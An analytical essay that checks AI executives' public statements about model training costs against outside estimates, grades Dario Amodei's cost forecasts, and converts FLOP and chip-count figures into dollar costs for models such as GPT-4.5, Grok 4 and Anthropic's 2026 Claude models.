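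Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that the company's new model, Mistral Large, had cost around $20 million to train, compared with $50 million or more for OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024). He did not show how he calculated the figure. Stanford HAI later used cloud prices to estimate the cost of Mistral Large at $41 million, about twice Mensch's figure.

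A gap of about twofold is typical between costs based on cloud prices and amortized costs, and a startup may also negotiate a discount. The outside figure is weak evidence here too, because Stanford HAI's report doesn't show how it was calculated for this model, and Mensch's own remark may have been an input.

Mensch's comparison with OpenAI deserves less weight than his figure for Mistral. He could check Mistral's costs but not OpenAI's, and Altman had already said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. "$50 million or more" doesn't contradict that, but the two executives may have been describing different things. If $20 million covered only the final training run for Mistral Large and $100 million was the minimum cost of GPT-4's whole development, comparing them exaggerates Mistral's advantage.

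Mistral had disclosed more about its first model in 2023. It would not name a cost, but it told Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, that training had taken around 200,000 GPU-hours. Sifted converted this into $400,000 to $450,000. The GPU-hours are more useful to outsiders than a dollar figure would have been, because anyone can apply a different hourly price to them.

### The statements compared

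The table compares each stated cost with the outside figure for what the executive most likely meant. The last column divides the stated cost by the outside figure, so a value above 1 means the executive's figure was higher.

| Speaker and model | Date | Words | Likely quantity | Outside figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, GPT-4 | April 2023 | "More than" $100 million | Development cost | $140–190 million | At least 0.5–0.7 |
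| Zuckerberg, Llama 3 models | July 2024 | "Hundreds of millions of dollars" | Computing for the whole development | $173 million at $2 an hour | At least 1.2 |
| Rao, DBRX | March 2024 | $10 million | Two months of cluster time | $8.6 million at $2 an hour | 1.2 |
| Ghodsi, DBRX | After 2024 | $4 million | Final training run | $4.2–9.7 million from the operation count | 0.4–1.0 |
| Mostaque, Stable Diffusion | 2022 | About $600,000 | Cloud-price cost | $210,000 at $1.40 an hour | 2.9 |
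| Mensch, Mistral Large | February 2024 | Around $20 million | Final training run | $41 million from cloud prices | 0.5 |

Every stated sum is within a factor of three of its outside figure, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. We identified the cost each executive probably meant partly by asking which reading would make the statement true, and the possible readings give very different sums. An executive could therefore misstate a cost severalfold and still be close to the figure for another reading. Most of the outside figures also depend on hours or chip counts that the companies supplied.

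Executives at five companies chose to make these six statements, for different reasons. Mensch told the Journal that he wanted Mistral to be "the most capital-efficient company" in AI, and a low training cost supports that ambition. Zuckerberg was explaining very large investments, which high costs help to justify. No Google executive appears in the table, and neither does Amodei, who gave a cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only later, during an argument about DeepSeek. Companies can stay silent if their costs are embarrassing or if rivals would like to know them.

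This group is too small and self-selected to give an error rate for executives in general, but it can show that particular mistakes happen. DBRX's developer announced a specific and plausible cost, and its chief executive later replaced it with two very different ones. The models are also old, and the largest dates from July 2024. When an executive names a cost for a more recent frontier run, outsiders usually have no chip-hour figures to check it against.

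## Executives on runs in progress and future costs

Amodei has given dollar figures for unfinished or future models every year since 2023. Nearly all of them describe "models" or "companies" in general, not a particular model that Anthropic was training, which affects how much he could have known. He can look up what an Anthropic run has cost so far and what the company has budgeted for the rest. For a rival's run, he relies on hearsay and his own experience of what such a model would take. For a run that nobody has started, he relies on a trend and some plans, both of which can change. He often mixes these kinds of claims within a sentence or two.

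### A rule for grading the forecasts

No one can grade a forecast unless it gives a date, a sum and what the sum covers. Where Amodei didn't say what the sum covered, the figure he gave for current models often narrows it down. For example, if he says that today's models cost $100 million, he can't mean the cluster, because GPT-4's cluster cost about $800 million.

The grades below compare each forecast with the estimated cost of the most expensive model that outsiders have priced for the same period. A forecast held if the outside estimate is within a factor of three of it, and missed otherwise. This margin is generous, but Amodei usually allows himself a factor of two or three, and the outside estimates are no more precise. A forecast is undecidable if it has no date, or if two reasonable readings of the quantity lead to different grades. It is open if the deadline hasn't passed or outsiders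 can't yet price the models. Statements with "may", "could" or "perhaps" get no grade, since almost nothing could prove them wrong.

For comparison, at cloud prices, GPT-4 cost $79 million to train in 2023, Llama 3.1-405B $170 million in 2024, GPT-4.5 roughly $390 million in February 2025 and Grok 4 $490 million in July 2025. Poleg's chart of the most expensive runs, which goes up to July 2026, shows none above $490 million.

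### The forecasts of 2023

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel offered Amodei a guess that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost $100 million each. Amodei replied that this order of magnitude "in very broad terms is not wrong". He expected the money spent on the largest models to rise "by like a factor of 100 or something", but gave no date. Patel later asked how Anthropic would keep up in two to three years, when its rivals would be doing $10 billion training runs. Amodei answered without disputing the $10 billion figure, but that does not amount to a prediction.

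Meyer attributes a firmer forecast to Amodei in the same month: models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". Those words are not in Patel's transcript, and a search found no other original source for them.

In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Amodei said that the most expensive models of the day "by all accounts" cost "about $100M, plus or minus a factor of 2". He expected "from multiple players, models on the order of $1B" in 2024, and models "on the order of several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025. He said he wouldn't give exact numbers. His company had just trained Claude 2, so his use of "by all accounts" suggests that he was passing on what people said about GPT-4.

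Neither the 2024 forecast nor the 2025 forecast came true. The most expensive 2024 release in Stanford HAI's cost estimates was Llama 3.1-405B, at about a sixth of $1 billion. GPT-4.5 was in training that year and may have cost $1 billion, but it was one model from one company, and Amodei had expected several. In 2025, Grok 4 cost about a sixth of the forecast amount, even if "several billion" means only $3 billion.

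These grades assume that Amodei meant the cost of renting computing for the final run, which is how he defined cost the following year. If he meant computing for the model's whole development, the median factor of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues would raise Llama's $170 million to $374 million and Grok 4's $490 million to $1.1 billion. Both forecasts would then be just close enough to count as correct on size, but Amodei would still need a second company at that level in 2024.

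### What he meant in April 2024

Amodei gave his clearest definition of cost to Ezra Klein of the New York Times on 12 April 2024. He explained that the number of chips multiplied by the time they run "is essentially dollar value", because "you rent them by the hour" (transcript extracts in New Savanna's *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve*, 2024).

Amodei put the training cost of current models at around $100 million, "plus or minus factor two or three". He said models already in training, due later that year or early the next, were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and he expected "more towards $5 or $10 billion" for 2025 and 2026. Klein extended the series to $100 billion. Amodei agreed that building the largest models was getting more and more expensive, but did not endorse that figure.

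Multiplying chips by hours at a rental price gives a cloud-price cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed that Amodei's $1 billion was an amortized cost, so they compared it with the wrong one of their two trends. If the amortized cost of the largest run grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would reach about $185 million at the end of 2024, and Amodei's figure is more than five times that. If the cloud-price cost grew 2.5 times a year from $79 million, it would reach about $390 million, and his figure is only 2.5 times that. Much of the apparent disagreement between Amodei and the study therefore comes from comparing two kinds of cost.

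Whether he was right also depends on which cost he meant. GPT-4.5 is the best test of his remark about runs in progress, because it came out in early 2025, when he said such models would. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for it implies about 185 million chip-hours, which would cost about $390 million to rent. If OpenAI's supplier paid $30,000 per chip and the chips were a year old, the amortized cost was about $160 million. Buying the whole cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips at that price would have cost $1.2 billion to $3 billion.

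Grok 4 is the most expensive 2025 model with an outside estimate. xAI said it used a cluster of about 200,000 chips, which would cost about $6 billion at the same price per chip. The last row uses the yearly spending totals for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025.

| If he meant | Current models at $100 million | In training, close to $1 billion | $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
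| Amortized cost | Fits: GPT-4, $40 million | Missed: GPT-4.5, $160 million | Missed: Grok 4, $490 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Fits: GPT-4, $79 million | Held: GPT-4.5, $390 million | Missed: Grok 4, $490 million |
| Acquisition cost | Does not fit: GPT-4, $800 million | Held: GPT-4.5, $1.2–3 billion | Held: Grok 4, $6 billion |
| Yearly research compute | Does not fit: OpenAI, $5 billion | Missed, too low: OpenAI, $5 billion | Held: Anthropic, $4.1 billion |

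Reading Amodei's figures as cloud prices fits both his definition and his figure for current models. On that reading, he was right about the runs in progress but wrong about 2025. Someone could defend his $5 billion to $10 billion forecast by saying he meant clusters or yearly budgets, but then his figure for current models was too low by a factor of eight or more, and he was in a far better position to know present costs than future ones.

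He was only narrowly right, though. The outside figure had to be at least $333 million, and the range for GPT-4.5 is $130 million to almost $1.2 billion.

It is also doubtful that Amodei was describing Anthropic's own runs when he said of the billion-dollar models, "that's already happening". By his own later account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two months after the interview, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, also cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-sized line, and the company may have had a larger model in training that it never released. If it did not, Amodei was talking about his competitors.

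It is not yet clear whether the forecast for 2026 is right. Epoch AI's cost trend implies $2.6 billion for mid-2026, which would be close enough to $5 billion to count as correct. No individual estimate comes near that, and Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars at most. But outsiders know very little about the largest runs at OpenAI and Google this year.

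### From models to clusters

Two months after the Klein interview, Amodei spoke to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). He again put the cost of current models at "a hundred million" and of those in training at "more like a billion". He thought that "in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027" costs would reach "10 or a hundred billion". When Tangen asked whether a model would cost $10 billion the next year, Amodei said training at that level "could start sometime in 2025".

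This forecast is very hard to prove wrong. Its two sums differ by a factor of ten, its three-year window hasn't closed, and a run that starts in 2025 may not produce a model until 2026. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model* overlooked the difference between starting a run and producing a model, and reported that he predicted $10 billion models could start "appearing" within a year.

Amodei also told Tangen that Anthropic had raised a little over $8 billion in total. A $10 billion run would have cost more than that, so he can hardly have been describing an Anthropic budget. At most, he was describing what he thought Anthropic or its richer rivals would be able to raise.

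The unit of cost became less clear in November 2024, when Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei about the limits of computing power and the expense of "building bigger and bigger data centers". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says his guess is that most frontier companies are operating at "roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three", referring to models that exist or are in training. He expects "a few billion" in 2025 and says companies "may go to above 10 billion" in 2026. He says they will probably have ambitions to build "hundred billion dollar clusters" by 2027.

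The question was about data centres, but the answer began with models and ended with clusters. The trade publication DCD reported it as a forecast about data centres, which fits the end of the answer but not the beginning.

This time, his figure for the present doesn't settle whether he meant the cost of a final run or of a cluster. A range of $333 million to $3 billion includes both the rent for GPT-4.5's final run and the purchase price of its cluster. The forecast of "a few billion" for 2025 was about right for the largest clusters but several times too high for any final run that outsiders have priced. Both readings are reasonable, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

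Amodei's remark about ambitions was unlikely to be wrong when he made it, because OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted a $100 billion data centre, as DCD noted in the same article. That doesn't show that anyone will have built one by the end of 2027, though Amodei did say he thought that "all of that actually will happen".

Over the 14 months these interviews span, Amodei pushed back his predicted date for a $10 billion model by about a year. In 2023 he thought it might come in 2025. In April 2024 he said 2025 or 2026, and by November he expected models to cost "a few billion" dollars in 2025 and more than $10 billion only in 2026.

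### Examples that look like data

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had expected AI to keep improving with scale as the cost of training a model rose to $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, "which now we're getting to", according to the council's transcript. "Which" could refer to the $10 billion or to the whole series, so nobody can check whether this statement is accurate either.

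That August he used similar sums to explain to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, why AI companies lose money. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes the explanation at length. "Let's say", Amodei began, that a company trains a $100 million model in 2023, a $1 billion model in 2024 and a $10 billion model in 2025. Each model earns twice its training cost in the year after its training. The company's results are then:

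- 2023: it spends $100 million and earns nothing, a loss of $100 million.
- 2024: it earns $200 million and spends $1 billion, a loss of $800 million.
- 2025: it earns $2 billion and spends $10 billion, a loss of $8 billion.

The losses grow every year even though each finished model earns back its cost, because the company is always paying for a successor that costs ten times as much. Amodei left out the cost of serving customers, which he said didn't change the basic picture.

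He offered this as an example, not as Anthropic's accounts. The two are easy to confuse because the first two sums and their dates match his earlier statements about real models, but the third sum can't be Anthropic's. Fortune reported that the company was on course to use up $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in, while the example shows a loss of $8 billion. The Information put Anthropic's total training spending that year at $4.1 billion, less than half of what the example gives to one model.

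Amodei used a similar illustration on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A model that cost $1 billion to train "last year" brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion overall. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses money. This time he called the numbers "stylized" and said he used them to avoid giving out information about Anthropic.

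The dates in the two versions also differ. In August 2025, the $1 billion model was from 2024 and the $10 billion model from 2025. Six months later, they were from 2025 and 2026. The figures are illustrations whose dates shift with the year the speaker is in. If they were actual costs, the two versions would contradict each other, so neither is evidence of what any model cost.

### Tenfold a year or 2.4-fold?

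In the examples, and in most of the forecasts before them, costs rise tenfold a year. At that rate, a cost of $100 million in 2023 would grow to $100 billion in 2026. It would grow to $1.4 billion at 2.4 times a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, and to $4.3 billion at Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5 times a year.

Outsiders' cost estimates best fit the slowest of these growth rates. At cloud prices, the cost of the largest known run grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, from $79 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. This rate would be too low if outsiders have missed a much larger run. But for costs to have grown tenfold a year, they would have to have missed a run that cost about $17 billion by the time of Grok 4.

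Amodei may have been thinking of model generations and assigning each one to a calendar year. A cost that grows 2.4 times a year takes 2.6 years to rise tenfold, which is a plausible gap between major generations. His steps of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion could then be a fair description of where costs are heading, but his dates would be much too early.

His own figures for computing supply also make a tenfold pace hard to sustain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this would about triple each year. He put the cost at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, or $100 billion to $225 billion a year for the whole industry, including the computing that serves customers.

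If a company's research compute triples each year while the cost of its final training runs grows tenfold, those runs take up a rapidly growing share of the compute. Denain and Wu estimated that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. At these rates, it would be about a third after one year, and after two years the final runs would need more than all of the company's research compute. A company can grow faster than the industry for a while and can move compute from experiments to final runs, but it can't keep doing either for many years.

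Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but Amodei does not buy computing as if that growth were certain to continue. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that the company must commit to data centres one or two years ahead. If revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, Amodei said, "then you go bankrupt". The same uncertainty applies to the cost of future models, because companies can only pay for them out of revenue or money from investors.

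Amodei's remarks to Emily Chang of Bloomberg in June 2026 are harder to interpret. In the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says that "in a year you'll have three times as much compute, or four times", adding that he won't give exact numbers. About a minute later he says Anthropic was "planning for a 10x a year growth in compute". He then compares this with the company's revenue, which had more than tripled in one quarter.

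The two statements about compute can't both be exact, and he may have meant revenue when he said "compute" the second time. Even if he did mean compute, Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers, so a tenfold increase would not make the next training run ten times as expensive.

### The grades

| When | Statement | Kind of claim | Quantity | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Spending on the largest models up 100-fold | Forecast | Unclear, no date | Undecidable |
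| September 2023 | Models of about $1 billion from several companies in 2024 | Forecast | Cloud-price cost, by his later definition | Missed |
| September 2023 | Models of several billion in 2025 | Forecast | The same | Missed |
| April 2024 | Models in training close to $1 billion | Runs in progress, probably rivals' | Cloud-price cost | Held, narrowly |
| April 2024 | $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Forecast | Cloud-price cost | Missed for 2025, open for 2026 |
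| June 2024 | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025 to 2027 | Forecast | Cloud-price cost | Open |
| November 2024 | Most frontier companies at about $1 billion | Guess about rivals | Final run or cluster | Undecidable |
| November 2024 | A few billion in 2025 | Forecast | Final run or cluster | Undecidable |
| November 2024 | Clusters of $100 billion by 2027 | Forecast | Acquisition cost | Open |
| March 2025 | Models "getting to" $10 billion | Runs in progress | Unclear | Undecidable |
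| June 2026 | Growth of 10 times a year | Own company's plan | Compute or revenue | Undecidable |

The only statement that proved accurate was about runs already under way. The two that clearly missed were about later years, and both were too high, as was the 2025 part of the April 2024 forecast. So few statements can be checked that this is weak evidence of a general tendency, but it is a good reason not to use the remaining $10 billion and $100 billion figures as central estimates.

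Only the last statement is about Anthropic alone, and it isn't about a training run. Amodei's forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how reliable he is about the cost of his own company's models, the subject he knows best.

### Altman and the billion-dollar GPT-5

Other executives have given less precise figures. Zuckerberg's "many billions of dollars of compute" for future models had no date, so it can't be proved wrong. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*, reports Altman saying in 2024 that he didn't care what artificial general intelligence would cost, even if OpenAI spent $50 billion a year to get there. That figure is a yearly budget for a whole company, and Altman was expressing an attitude to spending more than making a prediction.

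AIbars' *OpenAI's Most Expensive AI Project Stuck in the Mud* attributes a much more specific figure to Altman, an estimate of as much as $1 billion for training a model of GPT-5's size. A search found no interview, speech or post in which he said this. In the page's headline, GPT-5's development costs "exceed" $1 billion, which turns an upper limit for one future run into a minimum for money already spent.

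The attribution to Altman may come from two neighbouring sentences in the press. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2025) reports Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In the next sentence it adds, without naming a speaker, that future models "are expected to push well past $1 billion". Someone summarising the passage in a hurry could easily credit Altman with both. The two websites probably drew on an older news story, so this is only a plausible explanation of the error.

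Until somebody finds an original source, the billion-dollar figure should not count as a statement by Altman. It may still be a reasonable guess about what such a run would cost, but it needs other evidence to support it.

AIbars also puts a six-month training run at about $500 million. OpenAI called the project Orion and eventually released the model as GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. The $500 million estimate is fairly close to the $390 million that Epoch AI's ranges imply. If a failed attempt of similar size came first, computing for the two runs would cost close to $1 billion, which could be another source of the headline.

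Outside evidence mostly suggests a lower cost for GPT-5 itself. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. If so, the final run probably cost a few hundred million dollars, although reinforcement learning costs more per operation.

Less cautious assumptions give a higher figure. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on 100,000 H100 chips for ten weeks and then used the same chips for ten weeks of reinforcement learning, the two stages would have taken 336 million chip-hours and cost between $670 million and $1 billion, at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI has not published the number of chips or the length of either stage, so this calculation shows only what it would take to reach $1 billion.

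Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) reported that, after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman said OpenAI made a profit on answering users' queries and that "if we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company". He was attributing the company's losses to all of its training, and did not say what GPT-5 had cost.

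## Statements about chips and computation, converted into dollars

Some executives describe a training run by its chips or computation rather than its cost. Musk usually counts chips. In December 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders gave an upper limit in FLOP for most of the company's recent models. Outsiders can convert either kind of figure into dollars, but they have to assume several other numbers, and the result depends heavily on those assumptions.

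### From operations to dollars

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the product of a chip's peak speed and its utilization gives the chip-seconds used. Converting these to chip-hours and multiplying by an hourly rental price gives the run's cost at cloud prices.

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% utilization and $2 an hour:

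10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

A company could use those chip-hours by running 25,000 chips for 116 days or 100,000 chips for 29 days, at the same cost. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, then of combining the lowest-cost assumptions and, separately, the highest-cost ones.

| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost |
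|---|---|---|
| Base case: 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization, $2 an hour | 69 million | $139 million |
| Rent of $1.50 | 69 million | $104 million |
| Rent of $3 | 69 million | $208 million |
| Utilization of 50% | 56 million | $111 million |
| Utilization of 15% | 185 million | $370 million |
| 8-bit numbers | 35 million | $69 million |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilization, $1.50 | 28 million | $42 million |
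| 16-bit numbers, 15% utilization, $3 | 185 million | $556 million |

The number format is the least familiar of these assumptions. The peak of 10^15 FLOP per second applies to 16-bit numbers, usually in the BF16 format. An H100 can work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8), and each operation still counts as one FLOP, so two companies could report the same total even if one used half as many chip-hours. In practice the gain is often smaller, because chips tend to reach a lower share of their peak in FP8.

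Reinforcement learning can raise the cost without changing the FLOP count. If half of the 10^26 operations are reinforcement learning, and the chips reach only 15% utilization during that half, the run takes 127 million chip-hours and costs about $255 million, nearly twice the base case.

The highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by a factor of 13, but either would be right only if every assumption erred in the same direction. For a quick check, $14 million per 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable rate. At that rate, the "few tens of millions of dollars" that Anthropic gave as the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would pay for roughly 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also trains on chips made by Google and Amazon, so for its models the H100-hour is only a unit for comparison.

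### Anthropic's 10^26 statement

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He credited fast progress in algorithms, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports.

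Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, said the same on X and added that many of the models had used much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered both men's remarks at length in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

In the base case, a model just below the limit cost slightly under $140 million, and one at a third of the limit cost about $46 million. The most expensive assumptions in the table give at most $556 million. These figures use cloud prices. If Anthropic's models follow the usual pattern, the amortized cost would be about half.

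It was initially unclear whether the count included reinforcement learning. McCandlish confirmed on X that it does, according to the pseudonymous user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong. If he had meant pre-training alone, readers could have inferred much less about the whole run from the limit. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the compute used for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of a frontier model's total.

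The word "most" counts a small, cheap model the same as the company's largest, so the few exceptions could be the very models whose cost people most want to know. Kaplan and McCandlish narrowed the possibilities by saying that some of the models under the limit had pushed the frontier, but they didn't name any. Vladimir Nesov, who posts his own estimates of training compute on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less.

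The 10^26 statement also covers only released models, so it does not apply to three internal models on Kaplan's chart, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model has the lowest loss on the chart and is the strongest that the company uses internally.

It is also unclear where one Claude model's count ends and the next one's begins. Nesov suspects that Anthropic often continues pre-training an existing model instead of starting again, and that Fable 5.2 is a longer-trained Fable 5.0. If Anthropic counted only the added training, which is just a guess, a later model could fall under the limit even though its total training exceeds it.

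A run's total leaves out other computing. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because experiments and synthetic data (training text generated by other models) still need so much of it. Epoch AI follows the usual practice of counting pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating this data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The usual total also omits the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning and, if the developer used distillation, the training of the larger teacher model.

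Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.4 billion in the base case, about 14% of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes to serving customers rather than to research. Inferring the cost of training a Claude model from Anthropic's total spending would therefore give a figure that is far too high, which may be one reason outsiders have overestimated it.

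### An outside estimator revises his numbers

Nesov's reply is unusually useful because he gave both his old and new assumptions. Before the statement, he guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4.x models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He now guesses about 25,000 H100s and BF16 arithmetic.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
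| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| FLOP, at six per parameter per token | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Cloud-price cost at 40% utilization and $2 an hour | $208 million | $101 million |

The FLOP and dollar rows follow from his other numbers by the formulas above. His FLOP total fell by a factor of four, but his chip count only halved because BF16 arithmetic takes twice as long. An outsider can therefore be badly wrong about the computation but much closer on the cost. Both of his chip counts imply a run of nearly three months, which is a normal length.

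Nesov's first guess had to fit what Anthropic appeared to earn from selling access to the models. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so when he lowered his estimate of the model's size, he explained the same profit margin by assuming that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving customers than he had thought. In all, he changed four assumptions to accommodate one new fact. The new set fits the statement, but so would many others, and Anthropic hasn't said that Opus 4.x is among the models below the limit.

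His example supports Kaplan's remark that outside estimates ran high, at least for one careful estimator. The error also affected forecasts of future models. Nesov had expected a 2027 frontier model to start with a pre-training run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8, but he now expects 1.5 × 10^27 in BF16. On H100s at $2 an hour, the revised run would cost about $2.1 billion, well below the $10 billion models that Amodei had forecast for 2026.

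Outsiders disagree most about the largest models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic had trained Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP. He based this on the company's overall supply of compute. Nesov supposes, in a worked example, 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview in Kaplan's data. In the base case, Greenblatt's figure converts to $1.4 billion and Nesov's to about $420 million. Anthropic's statement is compatible with both. Greenblatt's method is riskier because a company's total supply of compute does not show how much of it went into a single run.

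Most of the public reaction to the statement concerned policy. backslashN called it bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large clusters, since a developer might reach the frontier on a cluster too small to notice. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He calculated that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP even if newer methods are three times as efficient.

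The figure also matters for existing law, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. The statement supports that position but also amounts to an admission that several of Anthropic's own models may fall outside the current rules.

### Musk on Grok and Colossus

Musk's figures are mostly about xAI's clusters. In September 2024 he wrote on X that xAI had built Colossus, its Memphis cluster of 100,000 H100s, in 122 days and would double it to 200,000 chips within a few months. In July 2025 he said it had 230,000 chips for training, including 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, and that the first batch at a second site, Colossus 2, would be 550,000 chips. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* similarly describes the first cluster as having more than 200,000 chips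 of three types, with plans for a million.

A count of mixed chips is a rough measure even of computing power. A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in BF16, so Musk's 230,000 chips had about as much computing power as 275,000 H100s.

The chip count is a much weaker guide to the cost of a model. It gives the acquisition cost, about $6 billion for 200,000 chips, but the cost of a training run also depends on how many of the chips it used and for how long. The table shows what various runs on a cluster of 200,000 chips would cost at a cloud price of $2 per chip per hour.

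| Length of run | A quarter of the chips | Half of the chips | All of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $72 million | $144 million | $288 million |
| 90 days | $216 million | $432 million | $864 million |
| 140 days | $336 million | $672 million | $1.3 billion |

All nine runs took place "on a 200,000-chip cluster". The most expensive costs nearly 19 times as much as the cheapest. That range is wider than the FLOP figure's, even though price and chip type are fixed here. The longest run in the table lasts about as long as the gap between the releases of Grok 3, in February 2025, and Grok 4, in July. A cluster that size also does other work, including experiments, failed runs and smaller models.

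In April 2024 Musk said that training Grok 2 took about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. In January 2025 he wrote that xAI had finished pre-training Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2. The two remarks are compatible, because five times as many chips can do ten times the computation if they run for twice as long or at higher utilization. But Musk did not say in either remark how long training took, so chip-hours cannot be calculated from them.

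xAI said it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that xAI split compute equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, a first for the industry.

Epoch AI started from what was known about the resources behind Grok 3 and had to assume how much xAI had scaled up from there. This gave 246 million H100-hours, and so $490 million. The whole cluster could have done the work in 51 days, or half the cluster in 102 days. At 40% utilization, those hours amount to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above Anthropic's limit.

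Musk's tenfold ratio allows another check on Epoch AI's figure. Stanford HAI estimated that Grok-2 cost $107 million. If Stanford HAI used the rate implied by its Llama 3.1 estimate, about $5.50 per chip-hour, Grok-2 took about 19.5 million chip-hours, and Grok 3 would have taken ten times as many, about 195 million. If Grok 4 reused that pre-training and xAI added an equal amount of reinforcement learning, the total would be about 390 million chip-hours, or $780 million at $2 an hour. That is nearly 60% more than Epoch AI's figure, a tolerable difference given how many of the inputs are guesses.

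If "equal compute" meant an equal number of operations, the reinforcement learning probably took more chip-hours than the pre-training because its utilization is lower. So Grok 4 could well have cost more than $490 million, but it is very unlikely to have cost close to $6 billion, the figure from pricing the cluster. At $2 an hour, 200,000 chips would have to run for about 20 months to cost that much, and xAI released Grok 4 less than a year after it began training on the site.

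In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. This figure can't be converted into dollars, because the operation count depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and on the number of training tokens, and Musk gave neither. DBRX, for example, uses only about a quarter of its parameters for each token. The audited spending that later became public covers all of xAI, so it doesn't show what any one model cost to train.

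### Zuckerberg on Llama 4

Mezha notes that Grok 4 cost about nine times as much to train as Llama 3. Zuckerberg had expected a similar jump at Meta, saying on the company's earnings call of 31 July 2024 that training Llama 4 would likely take almost ten times the compute used for Llama 3. In October he said Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s.

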